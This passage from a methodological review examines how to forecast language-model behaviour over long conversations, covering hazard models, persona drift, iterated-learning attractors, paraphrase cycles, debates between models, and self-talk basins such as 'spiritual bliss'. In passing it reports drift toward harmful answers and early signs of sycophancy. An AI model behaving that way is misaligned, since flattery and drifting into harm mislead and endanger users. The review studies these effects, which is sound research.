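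The hazard can fall across a collection of conversations even when it stays constant in each one. Suppose that half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 30% per turn and the other half have 2%. Those with the higher hazard tend to fail first, so the average hazard among the survivors drops from 16% at turn 1 to 4.4% at turn 8. The marshmallow data are certainly mixed. Of the explanations for early claims that Bogdanov and colleagues analysed, 15 came from GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

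Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, had already reported 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The constant hazard model therefore fails, and Ord later concluded that the hazard probably declines during a task.

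Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the success curve can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant hazards can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs of it both survive to length t equals the chance that one run survives to 2t, and this remains true after averaging over any mixture of tasks.

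The test also applies to conversations. In the mixture of 30% and 2% hazards, 58% of conversations survive four turns and 45% survive eight. If an experimenter runs every opening twice, both runs should survive four turns for 45% of openings, the same share that survives eight turns in a single run. If all openings instead shared the same falling hazard, the figure would be 0.58², or 34%. The share of openings where both runs survive therefore differs by 11 percentage points between the two explanations, even though their survival curves are identical.

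When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, the results for five leading models in one release were evidence against a falling hazard. In another release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent, and faults shared between runs would bias it towards finding a rising hazard. Conversations have one advantage over METR's tasks, because a transcript records the same conversation at every length, while METR's data compare short tasks with different, longer ones.

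### Drift rates over long conversations

Forecasts of gradual change are usually straight lines. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) told three models to adopt a persona and fitted slopes to their behaviour over 100 turns. The sarcastic persona faded at nearly the same rate in two of the models.

| Change over 100 turns | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | −1.89 | −1.88 |
| Negative emotion | −2.82 | −2.88 |
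| Inappropriate communication | −2.91 | −3.00 |

DeepSeek's slopes would have predicted GPT's to within about 3%. They would have failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose slope for negative emotion was not clearly different from zero (p = 0.056). These comparisons use the published slopes after the fact, since the study did not test its fitted lines on conversations left out of the fit.

A straight line is also the wrong shape if most of the change comes early. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on a coding session of 1,242 turns, asking the same 25 questions at 12 points in the session. It also studied 57 sessions as a group. Behaviour often moved away from the normal assistant style early, and the difference did not grow steadily after that. Dividing the total change by the number of turns would therefore give a rate that is too low at the start and too high later. The size of the effect also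 varied greatly between models, and neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted it well, which makes it harder to forecast a new model's behaviour from related models.

Some published drift rates come from simulations rather than language models. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports simulated drift that becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and speeds up from 0.08 to 0.19 points per 50 interactions. These numbers reflect the assumptions built into the simulation, so they are hypotheses to test on real agents.

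### Self-driven and input-driven drift

These rates don't distinguish input-driven drift from self-driven drift. Input-driven drift follows what the user or the environment sends, as when a user moves from debugging to discussing a bereavement. Self-driven drift continues even if the outside messages stay the same or stop, and it is the only kind that can be forecast from the model's own state.

*The Assistant Axis*, which measured drift inside three models, has the most direct evidence on this. To build its scale, it recorded each model's internal activations while the model played roles from a list of 275, such as a ghost or a consultant. The default assistant's average activation minus the average over these roles gives a direction in the space of activations. A reply's position is how far its average activation lies along that direction, and a lower position means a less assistant-like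 reply.

The researchers then generated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding, and mostly did in those about writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate test, the position of a first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at the next turn, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52.

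To find what caused the movement, the researchers turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the next reply. These regressions, mentioned earlier, explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in its change. From these results, the researchers concluded that the latest message matters most.

The conclusion is plausible, but the second figure is weak evidence for it. In the linear map used earlier, if successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain at least half as much of the change as it does of the position, or at least 27%, for any carry-over s between 0 and 1. The figure is as low as 10% mainly because successive messages resemble each other, as they would when a user spends 15 turns on one emotional problem. A model with no carry-over would give 10% if it explained 65% of the variance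 in position and the effects of neighbouring messages had a correlation of about 0.56.

A direct comparison would predict each position from the latest message alone, from the previous position alone, and from both. It would also need a null model that uses only the conversation's topic (coding, writing, therapy or philosophy), because a message reveals its topic and average positions differ by topic. The study did not use the previous position as a predictor, and it reported no held-out test.

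If the latest message does most of the work, the consequences for forecasting are severe. The linear map becomes

x(t+1) = c + s·x(t) + b·u(t+1),

where u(t+1) is the content of the user's next message and b is the strength of its effect. When s is close to zero, the present position says almost nothing about the future. Someone at turn 5 who wants to forecast turn 15 has to forecast what the user will write at turn 15, and a dynamical model fitted only to the language model's replies can't do that. The regression is still useful as an alarm, since the message arrives before the reply does, but the warning is only one turn long.

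This also limits what we can learn about ordinary chat from self-play. In self-play, each model's input is the other's output, so the pair forms a closed system that can have its own dynamics even if each model only reacts to the latest message. Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. A drift rate measured this way may not hold when a person replaces one of the models.

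Earlier parts of the conversation also affect a model's answers. *ContextEcho* asked the same questions at every stopping point, so differences between the answers must come from the earlier transcript. In the long coding session, the models' answers scored an average of 0.72 points lower for assistant-like style, on a scale from 0 to 3, than answers after filler text of the same length. The gap remained after five rounds of compaction, in which software replaces old parts of the transcript with a summary. Much of the effect of the earlier transcript is already present early in the session.

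There is also evidence of drift without any outside input. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models generate a long sequence of their own answers and tracked the probabilities of the next one. For a consistent forecaster, these probabilities should form a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, so they can change but not in a predictable direction. The models' probabilities violated this condition by shifting systematically in the early samples, then stabilised on their own. Supplying some answers at the start reduced the shift. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) calls whatever drift remains after removing the user's influence "structural drift", but argues for it with a thought experiment and does not measure its rate.

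A better choice of internal state might predict its own next values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, trained a small network to compress a model's activations into 128 numbers and predict the next 128 from them. On held-out text, these numbers predicted their own next values better than the raw activations or several standard summaries did. They also gave early signs of sycophancy while the model was still writing its reply. The numbers may be predictable partly because they change slowly, since a quantity that changes little is easy to predict by repeating its last value. Each step is also a single token within a text, so the result does not show that the state at the end of one reply predicts the next reply after a new message arrives.

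### Evidence that accumulates

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the input at the centre of their model. They treat the text in the context window as evidence about which persona the language model should adopt. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

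Here N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, b is the model's initial leaning, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each further example count for less when α is between 0 and 1. The term a·m covers steering, in which researchers add a vector of strength m to the model's activations. The persona becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero, at

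N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With the made-up values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N* is 36. Steering that adds 2 to the right-hand side lowers N* to 16.

| Examples in the context | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without steering | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Probability with steering | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

In this model, behaviour hardly changes at first, then changes quickly, then levels off, whereas in the two-state refusal chain it changes fastest at the start. The state here is the amount of evidence so far, rather than the latest label as in a Markov chain.

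Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The context contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each with the answer that matched the persona. For each pairing of persona and language model, they fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths.

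The held-out results are among the best in this literature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and was 0.97 for N*. Two other models of similar size had correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 for probabilities, and 0.91 and 0.97 for N*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also had a correlation of 0.98 for probabilities. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that were already natural for the model.

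Bigelow and colleagues held out groups of two or three neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the formula to the rest, using contexts of every length. The results therefore show that the formula interpolates between steering strengths, but not that it predicts long contexts from short ones. A natural null model would copy the curve from the nearest strength in the training data, and it might do nearly as well, since most of the strengths were only 0.1 apart. The formula's constants were also specific to each language model and persona, so a new model needs a new fit.

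A harder test would be to fit the constants to the existing data for contexts of up to 16 examples and predict the probabilities at 128. The result would also help to distinguish this account from the one based on equilibrium levels, because if γ is positive and α is below 1, more examples push the probability towards 100%, whereas an equilibrium can lie anywhere. In Temkit's experiment, described earlier, a run of one-sided answers shifted judgments by the same five points after 5 turns as after 50. The formula could fit that flat curve only if α were very close to 1.

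Even if the formula succeeded at 128 examples, it would not be a model of conversation. Each probability is an average over 100 sequences, so it does not describe the path of a single one. The examples also all point the same way, while a real transcript contains conflicting evidence. Most importantly, the experimenter chooses N, whereas in a conversation the model's own replies join the transcript and may count as evidence too. If so, an early reply in one direction would make later replies in that direction more likely, and two runs from the same opening could end at opposite extremes. The experiments could not show this because every answer in the context was fixed in advance.

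## Where conversations end up

A theory from research on language change predicts where transmission chains end up. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains in which each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers a language from them and produces new sentences for the next. They proved that, under certain conditions, the starting language has no effect in the long run, and each language appears as often as its prior probability, which is the probability learners give it before hearing any sentences.

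### Why chains of learners return to their prior

A Bayesian learner receives data d and considers possible conclusions h. It combines the prior p(h) with p(d|h), the probability of the data under each conclusion, to get the posterior p(h|d), the probability of each conclusion given the data. It then draws one conclusion at random from the posterior and generates data from that conclusion.

Suppose that one learner's conclusion already follows the prior. The data from this learner then have the overall probability p(d) = Σ p(d|h)·p(h), summed over all conclusions, and the next learner reaches conclusion h with probability

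Σ p(h|d)·p(d) = p(h),

summed over all possible data. The next learner's conclusion therefore follows the prior too, which makes the prior a stationary distribution. Statisticians use the same alternation, drawing data given a conclusion and then a conclusion given the data, to sample from complicated distributions. They call it Gibbs sampling. As long as the chain can't get stuck or cycle with a fixed period, it approaches the prior from any start.

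To illustrate the theorem, suppose that half of all pharaohs reigned for 10 years and half for 30, and that every learner knows this. Each learner hears how long a pharaoh has reigned so far and guesses the length of the whole reign. The experimenter then picks a random moment from a reign of the guessed length and passes it to the next learner. A given moment in the first ten years is three times as likely under a 10-year reign as under a 30-year one, so the posterior probability of a 10-year reign is 3/4. Any later moment must come from a 30-year reign.

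| How the learner guesses | Chance of going from 10 to 30 | Chance of going from 30 to 10 | Long-run share of 30-year guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the correct posterior | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |
| Treats the years so far only as a minimum | 1/2 | 1/6 | 75% |
| Always picks the more probable reign | 0 | 1/3 | 0% |

The learners in the first row return to the prior, as the theorem requires. Those in the second row know just as much about pharaohs but overlook how the experimenter chose the moment, and their chains end up with three long reigns for every short one. In the third row, a guess of 10 can never change back to 30, so every chain eventually reaches 10 and stays there.

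Griffiths and Kalish analysed learners who always choose the most probable conclusion and found that their chains still favour conclusions with a high prior, but not in proportion to it. In their two-language example, if the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, the formula gives the favoured language a long-run share of 95%, whether its prior probability is 51% or 90%. A language model with greedy decoding is closer to these learners, while one sampled at a temperature of 1 is closer to the learners in the theorem.

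This is the strongest theory of endpoints in the literature because it predicts the whole distribution of final states from the learners' prior, which exists before the chain begins. But this is a forecast only if someone measures the prior separately, since a prior inferred only from the end of the chain will match it automatically. In a test reported in Kalish (2007), people learnt a relationship between quantities from one another's answers, and the chains converged to the learners' biases as predicted. The theorem assumes that each learner sees only the previous learner's data, so it doesn't cover chat.

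### Priors elicited from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains with GPT-4. In one, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and it predicted his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at a temperature of 1. The other questions covered coin flips, the reigns of pharaohs, films' box-office takings and running times, the lengths of poems, baking times for cakes, and the strength of causes.

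Only the causal chains had an independent check on GPT-4. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein had a gene switched on, and how many of 16 unexposed fragments did. It then estimated how strongly the protein and background causes affected the gene, and the program simulated new counts from these estimates. After 12 steps, Zhu and Griffiths took the distribution of the estimates as GPT-4's prior. They collected fresh judgments, with groups of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and tried to predict them with three Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. One of these priors, called "sparse and strong", came from earlier research on people and favours a few powerful causes.

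| Effect of the protein | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the gene on | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Switches the gene on | Typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Switches the gene off | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Switches the gene off | Typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, is the natural null model. The prior from the chains does better on three of the four measures and slightly worse on the fourth, but only the correlation for preventive causes improves by much. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. The table supports a weaker claim, that the endpoints of the chains contain some information about how GPT-4 answers new questions of the same kind.

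For the other quantities, Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's final distributions with those from human chains by eye, because the human data were available only as figures. The peaks matched for everyday quantities, but the whole distribution sometimes differed, most clearly for pharaohs, whose reigns people overestimate. A match with the human distributions can't show that GPT-4's chains ended at GPT-4's prior. Some chains were also barely long enough to converge. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains for film takings needed 11 of the 12 steps, and those for poems needed 10.

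Chains about future events gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Nothing outside the chains confirms that these are GPT-4's prior beliefs. The second row of the pharaoh table is a reason for caution, since a chain will settle away from the model's prior if the model misunderstands how the program chooses its numbers.

These chains would allow a forecast that doesn't depend on Bayes. The prompt in the lifespan chain is the same at every step except for one number, so the ages form a Markov chain by construction, with no lumpability problem. An experimenter could ask GPT-4 about each age many times in separate calls, build the transition matrix from the answers and calculate its stationary distribution before running any chains. They could then test the calculation by comparing that distribution with step 12, and test the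 theory by comparing it with a separately measured prior.

### From the first text to the fiftieth

Perez and colleagues preferred not to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. For each model, task and text property in their telephone-game experiment, they fitted a straight line to 100 chains, predicting the value at generation 50 from the value in the original text:

final value = I + s·(initial value).

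They then treated the line as a map and applied it repeatedly. For a line with intercept I and slope s, the attractor is the map's fixed point, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − |s|. A strength of 1 means that the final text's value does not depend on the initial value.

Suppose that positivity is scored from −1 to 1 and that its line has an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4. The attractor is at 0.3/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5, and its strength is 0.6.

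| Initial positivity | Generation 50 | Generation 100 | Generation 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The experiment ran for 50 generations, which is one application of this map. If attraction is so strong (s so close to zero) that the chains have already arrived at the attractor, its calculated location, I/(1 − s), is almost the same as I, the average of the final texts. Otherwise, the location is a forecast about generations 100, 150 and beyond, extrapolated from the data.

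The extrapolation is also sensitive to small changes in the slope s when s is close to 1. With an intercept of 0.03, raising s from 0.95 to 0.97 moves the attractor from 0.6 to 1.0, the end of the scale.

As in the drift regressions, noisy scores produce attractors of their own. A fitted line always passes through the point where both variables take their average values, so the formula for the location can also take the form

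I/(1 − s) = initial average + (final average − initial average)/(1 − s).

If the texts don't change and only their scores fluctuate, the two averages match and the apparent attractor is at the average score of the starting texts, whatever the slope. The slope will still be below 1, for the reason given under regression to the mean. Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but noise alone would have produced the same result. This is more of a concern because they picked starting texts to cover the full range of scores, including the extremes.

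A second set of starting texts with a different average would distinguish a real attractor from a false one, because only a false one would move with the average. Perez and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with 100 starting texts instead of 20, and nearly all the estimates agreed with the originals. But they selected the new texts by the same procedure, so even a false attractor would probably have stayed in place.

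Toxicity quickly fell to near zero in all models. Noise can't explain this, because the average itself moved. The results also depended heavily on the task. One chain began with an insulting message to a former friend about service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of "continue", GPT-3.5 had turned it into a tender tribute to someone who had died, while 50 rounds of "rephrase" left a shorter, politer message that still ended the friendship. Across models and properties, attraction was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". This makes sense, because an agent told to continue a text passes on only the new part, so most of the original is gone after a few steps.

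Perez and colleagues used the first 10 generations to forecast generation 50, then checked the forecast only by eye, on the same chains they had used to make it. The texts had moved toward the predicted attractors, and their final spread appeared to match the attractors' predicted strength. One predicted attractor fell outside the range of the plot. A simple null model is that the texts have the same distribution at generation 50 as at generation 10. This would be hard to beat for toxicity, which settles early.

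The first 10 generations also give a prediction that tests the map itself. If the same linear map acts at every generation, the slope after 50 generations should be the fifth power of the slope after 10, so a slope of 0.8 would fall to 0.33. If it stayed at 0.8, the texts would keep a permanent trace of their origins, and the single attractor that the formula locates would not exist.

Sudden changes also make forecasting difficult. In one "continue" chain, Mistral 7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step at generation 14. This changed the length of the text far more than any gradual drift, and a forecast from the first 10 generations could not have anticipated it. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis and discuss them separately.

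### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Repeatedly paraphrasing a text can lead to a cycle instead of a fixed point. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. In each round, the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input for the next round. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

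They measured this with the score

τ = 1 − the average distance between each text and the text two rounds before,

where distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that stopped changing altogether would score a perfect 1, so τ can't identify a two-step cycle by itself. The evidence for alternation comes from the distances between all pairs of rounds, which form a chequered pattern.

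A deterministic rule that acts on a finite set of texts must eventually return to a text it has already produced. Always keeping the most probable candidate makes the process nearly deterministic, so a cycle of some length was expected. The experiment was needed to show that the cycle is so short and starts so early. When the program picked a candidate at random instead, the cycles became weaker.

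Wang and colleagues found the period of two in the data and explained it afterwards. Paraphrasing is invertible, meaning that the original sentence is a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase, so a model can always satisfy the instruction by returning to the original. They used this to predict cycles in other invertible tasks. On longer texts, τ was 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.65 for making informal text formal and 0.87 for translating back and forth.

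This is a real prediction about new tasks, but an easy one to meet. Translation back and forth alternates between two languages by design, so the prediction could fail only if the wording in each language kept changing. Wang and colleagues also describe all of the tasks as invertible. A task that can't be undone, such as cutting a text to half its length each time, would test whether the cycle disappears as the theory predicts.

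Their most precise result came when they also showed the model the previous paraphrase and told it not to repeat either text. The period became three. As before, the model returns to the most recent text it is still allowed to repeat, which is now three rounds back. By the same reasoning, a model that must avoid the current text and k earlier ones should have a period of k + 2. Setting k = 2 should therefore produce a four-step cycle, and a single experiment could show this prediction to be wrong.

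The theory predicts only the period, not which two wordings a sentence will end up alternating between, and those wordings could differ in a property such as length. A study that records only every second text would miss the alternation. Perez and colleagues compared generation 0 with generation 50, an even number of steps apart, so a two-step cycle in their "rephrase" chains would look like a fixed point.

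### Endpoints of debates between models

Forecasting a dialogue means predicting where two different models will end up together. Ko and Geiping collected the right kind of data for this in 20-turn debates on topics ranging from the death penalty and corporate tax to school uniforms and Pokémon Go. They converted each message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the topic's average so that the result reflected how a model argued more than what it was arguing about. They used the last message as the endpoint.

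Ko and Geiping first asked whether each model's self-play debates end in a distinct region. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints around their centre. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

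The score can't fall below 1, however. The average squared distance between a model's endpoints and a rival's equals the model's own spread plus the average squared distance from the rival's endpoints to the model's centre. Dividing by the spread therefore gives 1 plus a number that is never negative. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Gemini Flash's endpoints, for example, lie closer on average to Nemotron's centre than Nemotron's own endpoints do.

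There is better evidence that the model affects where a conversation ends up. Ko and Geiping found that endpoints from the same model were slightly closer to each other than to those from other models. Grouping by model scored only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, but random relabelling almost never gave such a result. Grouping by topic gave a negative score. However, an attractor should draw conversations together, and in five of the eight models, debates on different topics were further apart at the last turn than at the first.

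### Pull, contraction and noise

For debates between different models, Ko and Geiping describe each endpoint relative to the line from model A's self-play endpoint on a topic to model B's. If A's self-play endpoint is at (0, 0), B's is at (10, 0) and A finishes at (4, 8) when it debates B, then A's "partnerward pull" is 0.4, because it has moved 0.4 of the way towards B's self-play endpoint. Its off-axis displacement is 0.8, because it has moved 8 units perpendicular to the line and the self-play endpoints are 10 units apart.

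The average pull ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano, although nano had only one partner. Off-axis displacement averaged between 0.73 and 0.89. Contraction is the percentage by which two models' endpoints are closer together after a joint debate than after separate self-play debates. It averaged 23.6%, ranging from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash to 68% for the two small GPT models.

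Ko and Geiping conclude that such discussions converge to "predictable conversational regimes". These measures do not predict anything yet, because calculating the pull requires knowing the endpoint, which is what a forecast would have to supply. Any point, even one chosen at random, has a position along the line and a distance from it.

Random variation between runs also affects the measures. Only one of the 384 directions in the space lies along the line, so nearly all random movement counts as off-axis displacement. Random variation also creates an apparent pull, because if chance puts A's self-play endpoint unusually far from B, A's next endpoint will probably be closer to B even if B has no influence. The middle column below gives the approximate values for two models that ignore each other, when the mean squared random variation in each endpoint equals the squared distance between the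 models' true averages.

| | No influence, only noise | Ko and Geiping's results |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerward pull | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Off-axis displacement | 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| Contraction | 0% | 23.6% on average |

Ko and Geiping checked the off-axis part in a similar way. They replaced each endpoint from a mixed debate with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic. The average displacement was 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates, so ordinary differences between topics could account for most of it. They did not report the pull for these substitutes, which would have shown how much of the pull in the debates is real.

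Contraction is the better evidence of influence, since noise alone gives a value near zero. Its interval excluded zero in 12 of the 16 mixed pairs. But some of the contraction may come from a shared sub-topic. The two endpoints of a mixed debate come from the same conversation, where each side answers the other, while the self-play endpoints come from separate conversations. Two messages about the same sub-topic will be close in meaning whatever the models' characters. Comparing A's endpoint from one debate with B's endpoint from a second debate between the same models would remove this effect.

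Nor does closeness in this space mean agreement. Grok's final messages resembled its opponents' while its stated position on the topic hardly moved.

### Leaving one pair out

The data would allow a proper forecast of grade four, to a pairing that the model has not seen. Six of the models debated each other in all 15 possible pairs. An analyst could remove one pair entirely, use the other 14 to estimate how easily each model moves and how strongly it pulls, and predict the missing endpoints:

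predicted endpoint of A with B = A's self-play endpoint + estimated pull × (B's self-play endpoint − A's self-play endpoint).

The self-play endpoints are fair inputs because they come from other conversations. After repeating this for all 15 pairs, the analyst would compare the errors with those of three null models: A finishes where it does in self-play, every language model has the same pull, and A finishes at its average position with its other partners on that topic. The third is the hardest to beat because it accounts for how A usually behaves on the topic and omits only the effect of its current partner.

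The published figures allow a partial test. For each pair of models, A and B, Ko and Geiping report a dominance score, which is B's pull towards A minus A's pull towards B. Suppose each model has a strength, like a chess rating, and dominance is the difference between the two strengths. Fitting the strengths to 14 pairs and predicting the fifteenth, for each pair in turn, gives a root-mean-square error of 0.19, compared with 0.31 from assuming that neither model dominates. The predicted direction is right in 14 of the 15 pairs, though in one of them the predicted margin is almost zero.

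| Model | Strength fitted to all 15 pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.02 |
| Gemini Flash | −0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.15 |
| Nemotron | −0.21 |

The prediction is least accurate for Gemini Flash against Grok. The other pairs imply that Grok should dominate slightly, by 0.10, but Gemini Flash dominated by 0.33. Overall, the asymmetry between models carries over to new pairings, which the original analysis did not establish. Noise may still explain part of this asymmetry, because a model whose self-play endpoints vary a lot will look easy to move with every partner. A second self-play run on each topic, treated as if it were a mixed debate, would measure that effect.

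Predicting which model moves further is much easier than predicting where the debate ends. Perez and colleagues ran chains that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models. In the debates, models also move off the line between the two self-play endpoints, which limits any forecast that stays on that line. As fractions of the distance between those endpoints, the typical pull along the line is 0.45 and the off-axis displacement is 0.82. Predicting that a model finishes at its own self-play endpoint therefore gives an error of 0.93, and knowing the pull exactly would reduce this only to 0.82, or by about 12%. Whether a better rule could reduce the error further depends on how much of the off-axis displacement recurs when the same two models debate the same topic again.

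## Basin sizes and energy landscapes

Two attractors can be equally stable and still differ greatly in how many conversations reach them. In a map without randomness, every starting point is either in an attractor's basin or outside it. In sampled conversations, the same prompt can lead to different attractors, so it has a probability of reaching each one, and the size of a basin has to be an average of these probabilities across prompts. Kaplanski found 35% disagreement between undisturbed runs of the same prompt. If there were only two possible endings and all prompts behaved alike, this would mean that a prompt leads to its more common ending 77% of the time and to the other 23%.

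### The same model with three basin sizes

Let h(x) be the probability that a conversation with opening x reaches the attractor by a stated turn and stays there until the recording ends. The size of the basin is

B = Σ μ(x)·h(x),

where μ(x) is the share of conversations that begin with x, and the sum runs over all openings. The language model and its settings determine h. Whoever chooses the openings determines μ. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model and three mixes of openings.

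| Opening | Chance of reaching the attractor | Open-ended experiment | Varied test set | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to talk freely | 90% | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| Philosophical question | 60% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Practical task | 5% | 0% | 60% | 95% |
| **Basin size** | | **84%** | **33%** | **8%** |

The model is identical in all three cases, so a figure such as 84% means little without its mix of openings.

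A team that had measured the three chances in the open-ended experiment and the test set could also use the formula to predict 8% for everyday use before looking at any everyday conversations. A clearly wrong prediction would show that openings in the same row are not alike, for example because everyday tasks differ from those in the test set. The prediction should be more accurate than a null model that reuses the share measured under the old mix.

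A Markov chain could forecast h itself. Suppose that a conversation is either practical or philosophical until it ends in bliss or in a goodbye. At each turn, a philosophical conversation reaches bliss with probability 0.2, reaches a goodbye with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays philosophical. A practical one turns philosophical with probability 0.1, reaches a goodbye with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays practical. A conversation that starts philosophical then ends in bliss with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. One that starts practical turns philosophical before reaching a goodbye with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), so its chance of bliss is a third of 67%, or 22%. Researchers could estimate the one-turn probabilities from short transcripts and test the forecast on long ones.

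No published study appears to have made this forecast for conversations, or to have predicted a basin's size by any other method before measuring it. Few studies have even measured basin size directly. Ko and Geiping's separation score, for instance, measures how far apart endpoints lie, not how many openings lead to each one.

### How often Claude reached "spiritual bliss"

The best-known candidate for a large basin is the "spiritual bliss" pattern. The online essay *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says it occurs in about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4, and cites the system card, the report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. The card does not give that figure. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and in 90 to 100% of the conversations the copies soon began to discuss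 consciousness or their own existence. The card states only that "most" conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30.

A percentage would depend on what counts as bliss. The card includes word and emoji counts for 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and several of those words and emojis could serve as a marker of bliss.

| Marker | Share of conversations containing it |
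|---|---|
| The word "eternal" | 99.5% |
| Folded-hands emoji | 42.5% |
| Om symbol | 32% |
| Spiral emoji | 16.5% |

None of these markers defines the basin well, because a word can appear at turn 5 and never return. Depending on the marker, the basin measured from the same transcripts ranges from 16.5% to 99.5%.

Changing the set-up had a large effect too. In automated tests that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached bliss within 50 turns. When the two copies could end their open-ended conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically without reaching bliss. The automated tests also differed from the open-ended conversations in length and in the other participant, so the gap between "most" and 13% can't be attributed to the openings alone. The 13% is probably the better guide to how often users will see the pattern,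 though tests designed to provoke misbehaviour aren't typical use either.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on several models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026). Each model had 200 conversations with itself, and each conversation lasted 30 turns. The opening instruction told the model to act freely, in wording that varied between conversations.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
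|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

With 200 conversations, the margin of error on 32% is between six and seven percentage points. These are the best measurements of basin size for any conversation between language models, because the number of runs, the length and the type of opening are all known. The figure for Opus 4.1 is low compared with "most" for Opus 4, but this may not mean that the models differ much, because the instructions changed between the experiments and the criterion for bliss may have changed too.

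The bliss ending did not appear from the 4.5 generation onwards, though zero out of 200 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.5%. Consciousness also became less common as the main topic, falling from 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Forecasting the next generation's share of bliss endings from Opus 4.1's would have given an error of about 32 percentage points, and a Markov chain fitted to Opus 4.1's transcripts would have done no better.

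### A survey from five openings

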